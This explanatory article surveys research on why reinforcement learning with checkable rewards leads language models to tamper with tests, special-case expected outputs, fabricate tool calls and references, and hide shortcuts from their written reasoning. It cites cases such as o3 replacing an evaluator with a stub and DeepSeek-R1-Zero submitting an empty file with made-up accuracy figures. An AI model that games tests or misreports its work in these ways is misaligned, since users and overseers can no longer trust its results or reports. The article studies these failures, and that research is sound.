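# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards as a source of reward hacking and hallucination

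## Reasoning models, chat models and rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program grades them, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. RLVR is the usual way to make a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A chat model answers without long reasoning, and its developers tune it mainly on demonstrations and human preferences.

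Since late 2024, evaluators and developers have caught some reasoning models cheating on programming tasks, reporting work they hadn't done and confidently stating falsehoods. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the best-known cases. Attributing this behavior to the training requires showing that reasoning models do these things more often than chat models with similar networks, and that the reward is the cause rather than something else that came with it, such as greater ability.

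### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network. Its architecture is a fixed arrangement of numerical operations, and its weights are the billions of adjustable numbers used in those operations. Training changes the weights but not the architecture, so it makes sense to ask which of the two a behaviour comes from.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably respond to a question with an answer.

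Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives it that habit. Developers collect prompts with good responses, and the network learns to predict the responses token by token, much as it did in pretraining. If the responses come from another model, usually a stronger one, the procedure is called distillation.

The next stage trains the model on human preferences. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network (the reward model) learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. A chat model's training more or less ends here, with the model optimized for human approval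 to the extent that the comparisons captured it.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*. They trained Llama 3.1, a model Meta had released publicly, with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, using a program in place of the reward model in the last stage. That stage used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with a constraint that code can verify. For grade-school mathematics, the program extracted the final number from the response and compared it with the known answer. On that benchmark, the program's reward worked better alone than with a reward model's score added. When they loosened the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the model drifted further and its average score over all benchmarks usually fell. Optimizing too hard for this reward can therefore make a model worse overall, even when the reward only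 checks whether a number matches.

The models in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model saw in training, went through the same three phases nearly two years later. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the small RLVR stage of Tülu 3 as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. It describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training, in which developers may even train specialised models and merge their weights. Commercial developers give few details about their training. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini (a safety report that accompanies a release) mentions "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", and its *o3-mini System Card* uses much the same phrase for the whole o-series.

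Reasoning models are also seldom trained with RLVR alone. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* that DeepSeek found reinforcement learning by itself was slow and produced unstructured answers that mixed languages. Doing SFT first fixed these problems, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning became the dominant recipe. A reasoning model therefore usually differs from its chat counterpart in the demonstrations it was trained on as well as in its reward.

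Claude 3.7 Sonnet is both a reasoning model and a chat model. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the company used reinforcement learning to teach it "extended thinking", a mode that users can switch on or off. Comparing its answers in the two modes shows the effect of reasoning at length before answering, but not the effect of the training, because both modes use weights that were trained this way.

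### The reward and the update

For the *i*-th answer to a problem, the usual reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer matches or the tests pass} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is an outcome reward: it depends only on the final result and not on how the model got there. (Lambert and colleagues paid 10 instead of 1, which is a matter of scale.)

The training algorithm has to turn these ones and zeros into changes to the weights. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same problem, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

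$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

The standard form also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a clipping rule limits the size of each update.

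Suppose the model writes eight answers and two of them pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives roughly 1.73 and −0.58. If only one answer passes, its advantage after division is about 2.65. If seven pass, each gets only about 0.38. Training therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a routine one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

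The algorithm gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it does not score the steps of a proof or remarks in the reasoning separately. A sound derivation, a lucky guess and a trick that exploits the grading program all get the same credit if they receive a reward of 1.

### Three behaviours

Test tampering means changing the tests or the scoring code so that a task counts as solved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, published several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. In one, o3 was given a set of competitive programming problems. It replaced the function that evaluates solutions with a stub that always reports success, and submitted a trivial program.

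Special-casing is subtler than test tampering. The model leaves the tests unchanged but writes code that returns the values they check for instead of solving the general problem. For example, if a test checks that a function turns 7 into 13, the model adds a line that returns 13 whenever the input is 7. Anthropic saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this, typically after several attempts at a general solution had failed, and often with a code comment marking the special case. Special-casing and test tampering are both forms of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended task.

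A model fabricates tool use when it reports a tool call that never happened or tries to call a tool that does not exist. Tools are programs that a model can call to run code, search the web or read files. For example, a user might ask for the average of a long column of figures, and a model that cannot run code might reply that it ran a short script and quote invented output.

Most people use "hallucination" to mean confident factual claims that are false or unsupported. In an example from Anthropic's system card, a user asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a scientific paper on sugar with references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would "invent credible scientific references", then listed more than 20 works without warning the user that many of them do not exist.

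These behaviours can be treated together because each may score better than the honest alternative when a program checks only the end of an answer. The grouping is not obvious, since tampering requires access to the grader and getting a date wrong does not. The explanation may hold for one behaviour and not another, so the evidence for each has to be judged separately.

Both models in these examples date from early 2025 and have long had successors. OpenAI lists o3 as no longer in production, and Anthropic has reached Sonnet 5.5. The two models remain the standard cases because METR published o3's transcripts and Anthropic named a cause for Claude's special-casing. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still reprinted METR's results for o3 in September 2026.

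### Hacking in training and hacking afterwards

In the narrower of its two senses, "reward hacking" happens during training. The model finds an exploit that earns reward, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to use it again. In a small example, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward based on both correctness and length. Its answers shrank drastically while the reward kept climbing, and by the end it had largely stopped reasoning and was reciting final answers from memory.

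In the broad sense, "reward hacking" covers any exploitation of an evaluation, including exploitation after training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out the double meaning in a footnote to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* and use "specification gaming" for what models do once they are in use.

METR's post uses "reward hacking" in the broad sense. METR notes in a footnote that the model receives no reward for its scores on METR's evaluations. METR takes the model's behaviour as evidence that it learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and that the habit carried over to presumably similar tasks.

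METR observed the cheating but inferred the training history, as the word "presumably" indicates. In one of its tasks, that inference affected what METR counted as reward hacking. In many runs, the model wrongly assumed that the answers to some contest problems were stored where it could access them, and it wrote code to read them. METR counted these runs as reward hacking even though there were no answers to read, on the ground that hacking in training might have instilled the behaviour. That seems a fair description of o3, but it would be circular to use these runs as evidence that training caused the behaviour, since the label is already based on that assumption.

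Anthropic was better placed to identify the cause because its automated classifiers detected special-casing in the training transcripts. The system card states that the behaviour emerged from reward hacking during reinforcement learning, but it reports no second training run without the flaw for comparison.

### The claim and what would support it

The argument for blaming the training is that the network stayed roughly the same while the training and the behaviour changed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues argue more specifically that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes a model game its specifications more often, even in settings unlike the ones it trained in.

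Each step of this argument can fail. Outsiders mostly have to trust that the networks are alike. The training changes more than the reward, since it also includes new demonstrations and practice with tools. For hallucination, it is also not settled that the behaviour changed in the way the argument requires. Hu and colleagues report growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but also a dispute over whether this holds for models that have had both SFT and RLVR.

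The claim also has to be about how often reinforcement learning produces this sort of behaviour, because other kinds of training can produce it too. Rogero gives an example from medicine. A network trained with supervised learning to spot pneumonia in chest scans was partly recognising which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

Five kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and some rule out more alternative explanations than others. The weakest is a report on a single model, which shows that a behaviour exists and what it looks like. METR's post is mostly of this kind. METR had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more than earlier models, but had not measured the overall frequency across models.

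Comparisons between models from the same maker are somewhat better. An evaluator can give o3 and an older OpenAI model the same test and count how often each one hacks the reward or hallucinates. But reinforcement learning may not explain the difference, because the newer model may also have a larger network, fresher pretraining data and more skill, and outsiders can rarely list everything that changed.

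Comparing sibling models, which share a network and pretraining but differ in later training, removes some of those doubts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3. In every pair, the model with more reinforcement learning gamed its tasks more often. The network's design cannot explain this difference, but other parts of the later training could, since the second OLMo model had also been through DPO and some of the others had trained against reward models on a wider range of tasks. Ability also complicates the comparison, because some of the earlier siblings made too little progress in the harder settings to have a chance to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell how much of the gaming in current leading models comes from exploits that earned reward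 in training, and how much comes from the general style of reasoning that such training produces.

Checkpoints are copies of a model that its developer saves during a training run. If a behaviour becomes more common from one checkpoint to the next while the starting point and method stay the same, the run is very likely responsible. Rogero cites such a study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, in which o3 increasingly put satisfying its grader ahead of following human instructions as training continued. But the model also becomes more skilled during a run, so the increase alone does not show whether the reward taught the behaviour or whether it came with greater competence.

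The strongest evidence comes from runs that differ only in the reward. Two copies of one model train on the same problems for the same length of time, but the exploit earns reward in only one run. If the behaviour appears only in that run, the reward caused it, at least for that model and those tasks. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's models, did something close to this when it trained a coding model with and without a blocker for reward hacks, an experiment that Rogero also reports. The blocker restricts what the model can do and leaves the reward rule unchanged, but it also stops the exploit from earning reward. Each condition needs a whole training run, so researchers outside the big companies tend to use models much smaller than o3, and someone still has to argue that the result applies to larger ones.

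## How a checkable reward can teach a model to tamper with tests

Checking that a program is correct for every possible input is usually impractical, so a developer who wants a model to write correct code uses tests instead. Tests are a good enough substitute as long as correct programs pass and wrong ones fail. A wrong program that passes is a false positive, and a model can make wrong programs pass by tampering with the tests.

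RLVR can reinforce test tampering that first occurs by accident. Suppose the model writes several answers to a problem, and one of them replaces the function that runs the tests with one that always reports success. The grader calls the replacement and gives the answer a reward of 1. The algorithm then makes every token of that answer more likely, including the code that replaced the function. On the next problem, the model writes that code slightly more often, so more of its answers earn the reward and the next update reinforces the tampering further. This can happen even if the model has no goal of scoring highly and no information that a grader exists.

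### Two groups of eight answers

How hard an update pushes depends on the rest of the group. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a moderately difficult problem: three correct programs, one hack and four honest failures. Four of the eight pass, so the average reward is 1/2. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = A_{\text{hack}} = 1 - \tfrac{4}{8} = +\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = 0 - \tfrac{4}{8} = -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

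The hack gets exactly as much credit as each correct program. On a problem that is too hard for the model, the eight answers might be one hack and seven honest failures. The average reward is then 1/8, and

$$A_{\text{hack}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{8} = +\tfrac{7}{8}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = 0 - \tfrac{1}{8} = -\tfrac{1}{8}$$

Here the update makes only the hack more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation would widen the gap between the hack and the other answers, because it gives more weight to rare successes.

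Even the first group favours the hack more than the equal advantages suggest. Three honest attempts gained 1/2 each and four lost 1/2 each, so honest programming as a whole came out behind, while the single attempt at hacking came out ahead. To put this generally, say that the model hacks in a share *p* of its answers, that a hack passes with probability *f*, and that an honest attempt passes with probability *s*. The expected advantage of a hack, up to a factor that depends only on the group size, is

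$$f - \big[\,p f + (1-p)\,s\,\big] = (1-p)(f - s)$$

This is positive whenever *f* is larger than *s*. Hacking therefore becomes more common wherever it passes more reliably than honest work, and it grows fastest on hard tasks, where honest work almost never passes. A hack that works only occasionally should disappear on problems the model can usually solve.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how the difficulty of problems affects whether a model learns to exploit its grader. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using GRPO with groups of eight, and had other language models grade the answers. Some of these graders accept nonsense, such as a single opening brace. Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and almost two thirds of the answers to easy ones, so an accepted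 nonsense answer received about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The two sets of problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty alone may not explain the difference.

Groups in which only wrong answers pass also occur with ordinary tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three small models on short Python problems with about three tests each. In 12 to 14 percent of the groups where anything passed, every passing program failed a different and much larger set of tests, and those programs received all the positive advantage in their groups.

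### A loophole, and a model that tries it

A hack can spread only if the grader has a loophole and the model sometimes tries it. Lyu and colleagues define a hack's exposure as the rate at which the model produces it multiplied by the rate at which the grader accepts it. If the model generates *N* answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded hacks per step is *N* times the exposure.

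Their untrained model almost never met the second condition. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 kinds of nonsense they were studying, and it learned no exploits from the graders. So they added examples of each kind, in different amounts, to a short round of SFT before running the reinforcement learning. An exploit took hold in 12 of the main runs. The exploit with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12. The one the grader accepted most readily came first in only 6, so an audit of the grader alone would have missed the first exploit in the other 6.

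Real graders meet the first condition fairly often. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. The environment around the tests can also leak solutions. During early training runs described in *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents for tasks such as software work, models recovered fixes from a project's version history or copied a finished implementation from a build folder. The developers then deleted the leaked material and began restoring protected test files before scoring. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar precautions and a second model that inspected submissions after they passed. Submissions it classified as successful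 hacks received zero reward.

A grader's error rate matters less than whether the model can trigger the errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on long sums while deliberately corrupting the grader. Moderate random errors mostly slowed training, but a grader that accepted any answer containing the word "python" ruined it. The model learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number presented as its output. By Gupta and Joshi's summary, its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model opened with "Certainly!" and then did the sum, usually correctly, though its accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time, as expected from the formula above.

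The same distinction probably explains why Zhang's leaky tests did so little damage. For each of three models, Zhang compared runs rewarded by the original tests with runs rewarded by about a hundred extra tests per problem. In the first model's runs on the original tests, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, both at the start and after 400 steps, and this share did not grow when training was extended to 800 steps. About half of these programs were wrong, and the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests. The leak inflated the training reward by more than 8 percentage points, but the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points on new problems. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts with assorted bugs. On the problem that leaked most persistently, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so the updates had no common trick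 to reinforce. Tampering is more dangerous in this respect, because the same few lines can work on every problem.

Models also differ in how readily they learn to hack a reward. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one with the problem and one with the test, and let them edit both. Only two learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The others got better at the puzzle, although they could have edited the test throughout training.

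Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not learned to hack and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to be hacks. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in over 96% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B still did not. When the researchers removed the hacks from Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data, its exploit rate stayed near zero, even though the loophole was still open.

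EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also suggests that a loophole alone may not be enough to teach a model to hack. The nonprofit research group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader and tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In the run the group illustrates, some of the apparent hacks were buggy programs that passed because the tests checked too little.

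A model's initial rate of hacking also doesn't reliably predict when hacks will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with loopholes and noted when hacks first made up half of the answers. Some models that hacked more at the start reached that point later than models that hacked less. Changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of answers per problem also changed the timing, even for the same starting model. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, and a better ordering of the same problems let training go on almost twice as long before hacks took over. Exposure is a good guide to which loophole a model will exploit first, but much of the timing depends on training details unrelated to the grader.

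### Training with and without the loophole

Several research groups have trained pairs of models, one with a loophole and one without. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs from Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on mathematics and programming, with the usual reward of 0 or 1.

The researchers built two kinds of loophole for each subject. The first put the solution in the prompt. In mathematics, the correct answer appeared before the question, where it could pass for a problem number, and in programming, a hint openly gave the solution. The second was a flaw in the grader, which accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem, or any program that contained the word "else". To check whether an answer was a hack, the researchers swapped in a wrong hint or graded the answer again without the flaw. The 3-billion-parameter model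 trained with hints in mathematics had learned to copy them, and it failed when the hint was missing or wrong. The model from the clean run had to reason its way to the answer.

These pairs show what reward hacking looks like once a model has learned it, but they are poor evidence of how readily it arises, because the definition of a hacking model partly guarantees hacking. Wang and colleagues define a hacking model as one that trained with a loophole and earned more reward than the clean model, and they kept training until that happened.

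Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, ran a better test of whether RLVR itself can teach a model to hack. They chose Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, two chat models from late 2024, because RLVR was not yet a standard part of such models' training. Any hacking habit would therefore be hard to blame on earlier RLVR. They trained both models with GRPO for 200 steps on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode, with a small reward for code that compiled and a much larger one for passing all the tests. The model could overwrite the function that ran the tests in only one of the two conditions, and no prompt told it to do so.

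Afterwards, Wu and Tang gave every model access to the test function and measured how often it hacked on new problems. They measured real programming ability separately, without that access.

| Model | Access to the tests in training | Exploit rate, with access | Problems solved, without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
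| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The difference is so large that other explanations are unlikely. The models in each pair had the same starting weights, problems and amount of training, and all the models had the same opportunity to cheat at the end. The models that trained with access also lost most of their ability to solve the problems without cheating.

Hacking rose, fell and then rose again in these runs. In the first ten steps or so, both models often rewrote the tests, but they wrote real checks that their own programs then failed. These attempts earned little reward, so the models went back to solving the problems, which were hard, and they had little success. After about 25 steps they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. The pattern recurred with five random seeds for each model.

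Wu and Tang suspected that the hacking returned because honest reward was scarce in the middle phase. When they switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama solved fewer of them and did return to it. They also limited how many correct answers could count towards each update. In both models, hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower. This second experiment is more direct evidence because it changes the amount of honest reward without changing the problems' difficulty.

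The experiment is partly artificial. Wu and Tang acknowledge that developers don't normally give a model write access to its tests, and say they did so to make hacking easy to observe. Both models were also already inclined to rewrite test functions in their early attempts, so training could reinforce that behavior. The same set-up produced exploit rates of 79% and 75% in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which had already been through reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also describes hacking in Qwen3-4B when the model could overwrite its tests.

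In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) compared two runs that differed only in the grader, which the model could not access in either run. Their puzzles describe trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to state a rule that explains the labels, for example that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. A loose grader checks only whether the answer gives each train the right label, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name without finding a rule. A strict grader renames the trains and cars and checks the answer again, so a list of names fails but a real rule still works.

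Both runs started from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and lasted about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. Under the loose grader, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the loose score kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. Under the strict grader, the gap stayed near zero. Listing the trains is closer to special-casing than to test tampering, because it leaves the grader intact and returns the expected labels. But a model can learn this kind of hack even when its developer has locked the test files. Each grader was used in only one run, so the exact size of the gap may be partly due to chance.

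### Hacking in Anthropic's production environments

All these models are small, and researchers built most of the loopholes deliberately. Companies have also seen reward hacking when training their own models. OpenAI's Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) reported that a reasoning model learned shortcuts such as rewriting grading scripts, according to Khalifa and colleagues.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking experimentally. They taught a pretrained model about ways of hacking, either by training it further on synthetic documents that described them or by describing them in the prompt. One method is to end the program early with a code that signals success, so that the test software records a pass. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real programming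 environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because they were open to such hacks. They tracked how often the model hacked and tested its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

The model learned to hack, and its behaviour elsewhere also got worse. Khalifa and colleagues list cooperation with malicious users and sabotage of code for safety research among the effects. In a comparison run, the researchers penalised hacks instead of rewarding them, which prevented both the hacking and the wider misbehaviour. The environments and the model's knowledge of the hacks were the same in both runs, so the difference came from whether hacks were rewarded or penalised.

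The study provides less evidence about how a model starts to hack, because the researchers supplied both conditions themselves by picking vulnerable environments and teaching the model about hacks beforehand. They showed that hacks spread in a company's real training environments once a model knows of them, but not that a model would discover them unaided.

### The reward or the method

In these experiments, models learned to tamper with tests because they could exploit the reward, not because of RLVR as such. Runs with sound graders produced hardly any tampering. Helff and colleagues found no appreciable gap under the strict grader. The models that Wu and Tang trained without access hacked only about 2% of the time when access became available. The second result is stronger evidence because those models had an open loophole and almost never used it.

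The runs with penalties support the same conclusion, because they left the loophole open but reduced the reward for using it. Khalifa and colleagues ran them on Qwen2.5-7B after the contaminated fine-tuning had primed it to hack. They cut the reward for a hack by a quarter, a half or three quarters, and in each case the exploit rate fell below 20% while the model kept getting better at the puzzle.

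The training method is still partly responsible. A loophole has no effect until some process selects the answers that exploit it, and reinforcement learning on outcomes is very good at selecting them. It raised the exploit rates of Wu and Tang's four models to 75% or more within 200 steps. It would be fairer to say that RLVR amplifies whatever the grader accepts, which is mostly correct work when the grader is good but can be tampering when it is bad.

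In these experiments, "sound" also means only that the grader was closed to the hack the researchers had in mind. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule blocking the winning exploit, a different exploit took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. Outside mathematics and programming, a fully sound grader may not be available. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. Even with the stronger of two graders, a reference panel rejected 15 to 28 percent of the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit.

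Another gap is that most of the clean runs were checked only for the hack rewarded in the loophole runs. A model trained only with sound graders might still cheat in an unfamiliar setting, which is roughly what Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suspect of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Wu and Tang's low rates are evidence against that suspicion, but they cover only small models, one kind of task and 200 training steps.

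Hacks that earned reward can carry over to other tasks. After contaminated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. An automated judge classed 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests as hacks, up from 3%. On HumanEval the model copied expected values from the visible tests into its code, whereas on the puzzle it had overwritten the test. Increasing the penalty during training brought the share of hacks down to 15%, still well above the original 3%. But even with the largest penalty, a hack earned a quarter of the full reward, more than an honest failure did.

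## Test tampering measured in reasoning models and chat models

Developers rarely publish the training runs behind the models they sell, so outsiders can't see when training rewards a hack. They can instead give the finished model tasks that contain a loophole and count how often it uses the loophole. The rate varies enormously, even for one model. OpenAI's o3 hacked in fewer than 1 in 100 runs on one collection of tasks, and in every run of one task from another collection.

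### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3

Anthropic saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-case tests during agentic programming, where the model writes code, runs the tests and revises its work without waiting for a user. It wrote expected values into its code after general solutions had failed, and sometimes edited the tests to match the code's output. This happened mostly when the model could not find a complete solution, when unusual inputs did not fit a general method, or when the tests contradicted each other. In that last case, no program can pass every test without cheating, and the model should tell the user about the contradiction.

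People who tried the model before release did not notice the problem because it rarely appeared in normal use. It was also absent from the 9,833 varied conversations in which Anthropic had another model check Claude's reasoning. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, and reduced but did not eliminate it before release. It advised developers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for long cycles of editing and testing a single file. Anthropic published no rate for the behaviour before or after the reduction, so the system card can't be used to tell whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this more than earlier chat models.

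METR found that o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of open-ended problems in AI research engineering, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30% or higher. METR suggests that the model hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function, which makes the function easier to bypass and may also prompt the model to try. RE-Bench problems may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

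Test tampering can require considerable skill. In one RE-Bench-style task, METR asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The program o3 wrote searched the running software for the answer the scoring code had already computed, then returned that answer. It also switched off the synchronisation the timer relied on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR took a task about speeding up a training script, added various instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. When told to avoid cheating or to solve the task as intended, o3 still planned a hack in most of its first responses. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs (70%, with a margin of error from roughly 46% to 88%), though METR expects that o3 could tell the scenario was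 contrived. Ignorance of what the user wanted is not a good explanation for the hacking. After one of o3's hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

METR's rates are probably too low, because both of its methods for finding hacks miss some cases. It inspected suspiciously high scores and had another model read the transcripts. METR compared these methods on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from October 2024 with no separate reasoning mode. Both methods found the same two hacks, the transcript reader found two more, and the score check found one that the reader missed.

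The comparison also means that a chat model hacked at least five times on RE-Bench, so reasoning training isn't necessary for this behaviour. METR did not count hacks in chat and reasoning models under the same conditions, so its post can't show how much more common hacks are in o3 than in chat models.

### Thirteen models on the same tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures test tampering in 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tasks resemble ordinary technical work: processing data, finding a fault in server logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. Each family of tasks has six steps, which a model does either separately or in a chain where later steps depend on earlier results. The prompt does not mention monitoring or oversight.

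Every task has an honest solution, but the model can also take shortcuts because it can read the grading scripts and some of the grader's data. Thaman argues that public benchmarks are commonly set up this way. In one log task, an honest solution takes about eight tool calls. o3 listed the files, found an index belonging to the grader and copied the answers from it in two calls. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small statistical model. It read the checking script, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures.

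Software rules classify each run from its log of commands and file accesses. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs, and disagreed with the rules on three of the flagged runs and none of the unflagged ones. The rules cover much more than test tampering. Skipping or faking required steps made up 31% of the exploits, reading leaked information 24%, and tampering with the evaluation 19%.

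| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
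| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

On standard tasks, o3 exploited the environment about 13 times as often as GPT-4o, a chat model from the same company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so more than six times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1-Zero did so 23 times as often as DeepSeek-V3. Thaman gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero and 0.1% to 2.6% for V3, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

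The few exploits by GPT-4o, V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consisted mainly of reading leaked information, while test tampering was among the main types for o1, o4-mini, o3 and R1-Zero. If anything, the overall exploit rates understate how much the two groups differ in test tampering.

Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. The paper's sample traces are reconstructions of common patterns, not real transcripts, so they add no evidence. Written reasoning is also an unreliable way to detect hacks. In a separate test by Anthropic, multiple-choice questions included grading code that revealed which answer the grader would accept. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to that answer, it almost never acknowledged in its reasoning that it had used the code. Thaman's rules avoid this problem by relying on what the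 model did.

### Harder tasks and a closed environment

The hard versions of the tasks have more data, more decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, but the same loopholes. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls, up from 12 on the standard tasks. All 13 models exploited the environment more often, including the two that had not done so on the standard tasks. The increases for those two are small enough to be due to chance, so Thaman relies on the pattern across all the models. That pattern would be expected if hacks become more attractive when honest success takes more work.

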